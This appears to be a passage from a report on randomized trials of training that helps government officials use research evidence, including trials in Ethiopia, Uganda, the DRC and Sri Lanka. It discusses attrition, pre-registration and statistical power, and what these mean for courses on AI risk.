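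Missing answers could ruin even a well-designed trial. ICF, a consultancy that ran a pilot trial of training for British civil servants, reports that it struggled to get participants to complete the final survey, particularly those who had taken the training. If the least impressed participants drop out, the course will look better than it is. The team should therefore include the test in the second course, when people have a reason to return. It should also register its main outcome beforehand, ideally a forecasting score or the evidence exercise. A course that raised confidence without changing either would then count as a failure.

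### Trials under way

Better evidence on general training is coming. The GRTD Research Commissioning Centre, which funds research for the British foreign ministry, has made 17 awards on evidence in economic policy, including nine to evaluate ways of increasing its use. One of these evaluations will test teams that work inside 12 government agencies in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to help officials use evidence. Its results should be the most relevant to technical fellowships.

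Two of the funded trials are in Ethiopia. In *Bridging the Gap*, Frölich, Gather and Pasha (2026) plan to assign up to 60 government directorates that work on trade to three groups. One will receive training and better access to research, a second will also receive mentoring and write analyses with researchers, and the third will receive nothing new. The mentoring group will test part of what Haynes and colleagues found promising. But the trial can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than most training has achieved.

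*Strengthening Evidence-Informed Policymaking* (Abate 2026) describes the other Ethiopian trial, which has about 360 senior officials in three equal groups. One group will take a course, another will take the course and be able to order quick summaries of research, and the third will have neither. Comparing the first two groups will show whether adding a second kind of help improves results, which Nduku and colleagues could not test. Both Ethiopian programmes started in the second half of 2026, and neither trial has results yet.

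*Building State Capacity for Evidence Use* (Günther, Tegha Megha-Bongnkar and Metzger, 2025) describes a trial in which 429 officials in the Democratic Republic of Congo were randomly assigned to a two-day course on impact evaluations or to no course. The researchers planned to ask participants specific questions about the studies they had received, to find out who had read and understood them. Organisers of AI-risk courses could copy this simple check. The course was due to finish in July 2025, but the registry lists no results.

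Rogger and Schuster (2025), in *Training Public Servants in Government Analytics to Improve Government Administration*, planned a much larger waiting-list trial of an online World Bank course, with 2,000 officials. The plan includes a survey of the officials' managers, who may notice whether anything has changed at work and have less reason to overstate the course's benefits. In Sri Lanka, de Silva (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, plans to give 30 officials an AI tool that searches policy documents and compare them with 30 others. With only 60 officials, the trial could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.73 standard deviations.

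The Ugandan trial comes closest to measuring decisions. *BRIDGE Trial* (Arinaitwe Makaaru and colleagues, 2026) will send 240 senior civil servants up to 18 policy briefs over 18 months. Some briefs will be technical and others will use stories, and either a fellow civil servant or an academic will present them. Two coders who do not know which version an official received will search cabinet papers and budgets for signs of influence. Because everyone receives briefs, the trial can show which version works best but not whether briefs work better than no briefs.

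Its scoring would also need to change before anyone used it for AI. Officials score the most points when they adopt a brief's recommendations and move money accordingly. That is reasonable if the recommendations rest on solid reviews, as the Ugandan team intends. On AI risk, officials would score points for agreeing with whoever wrote the brief.
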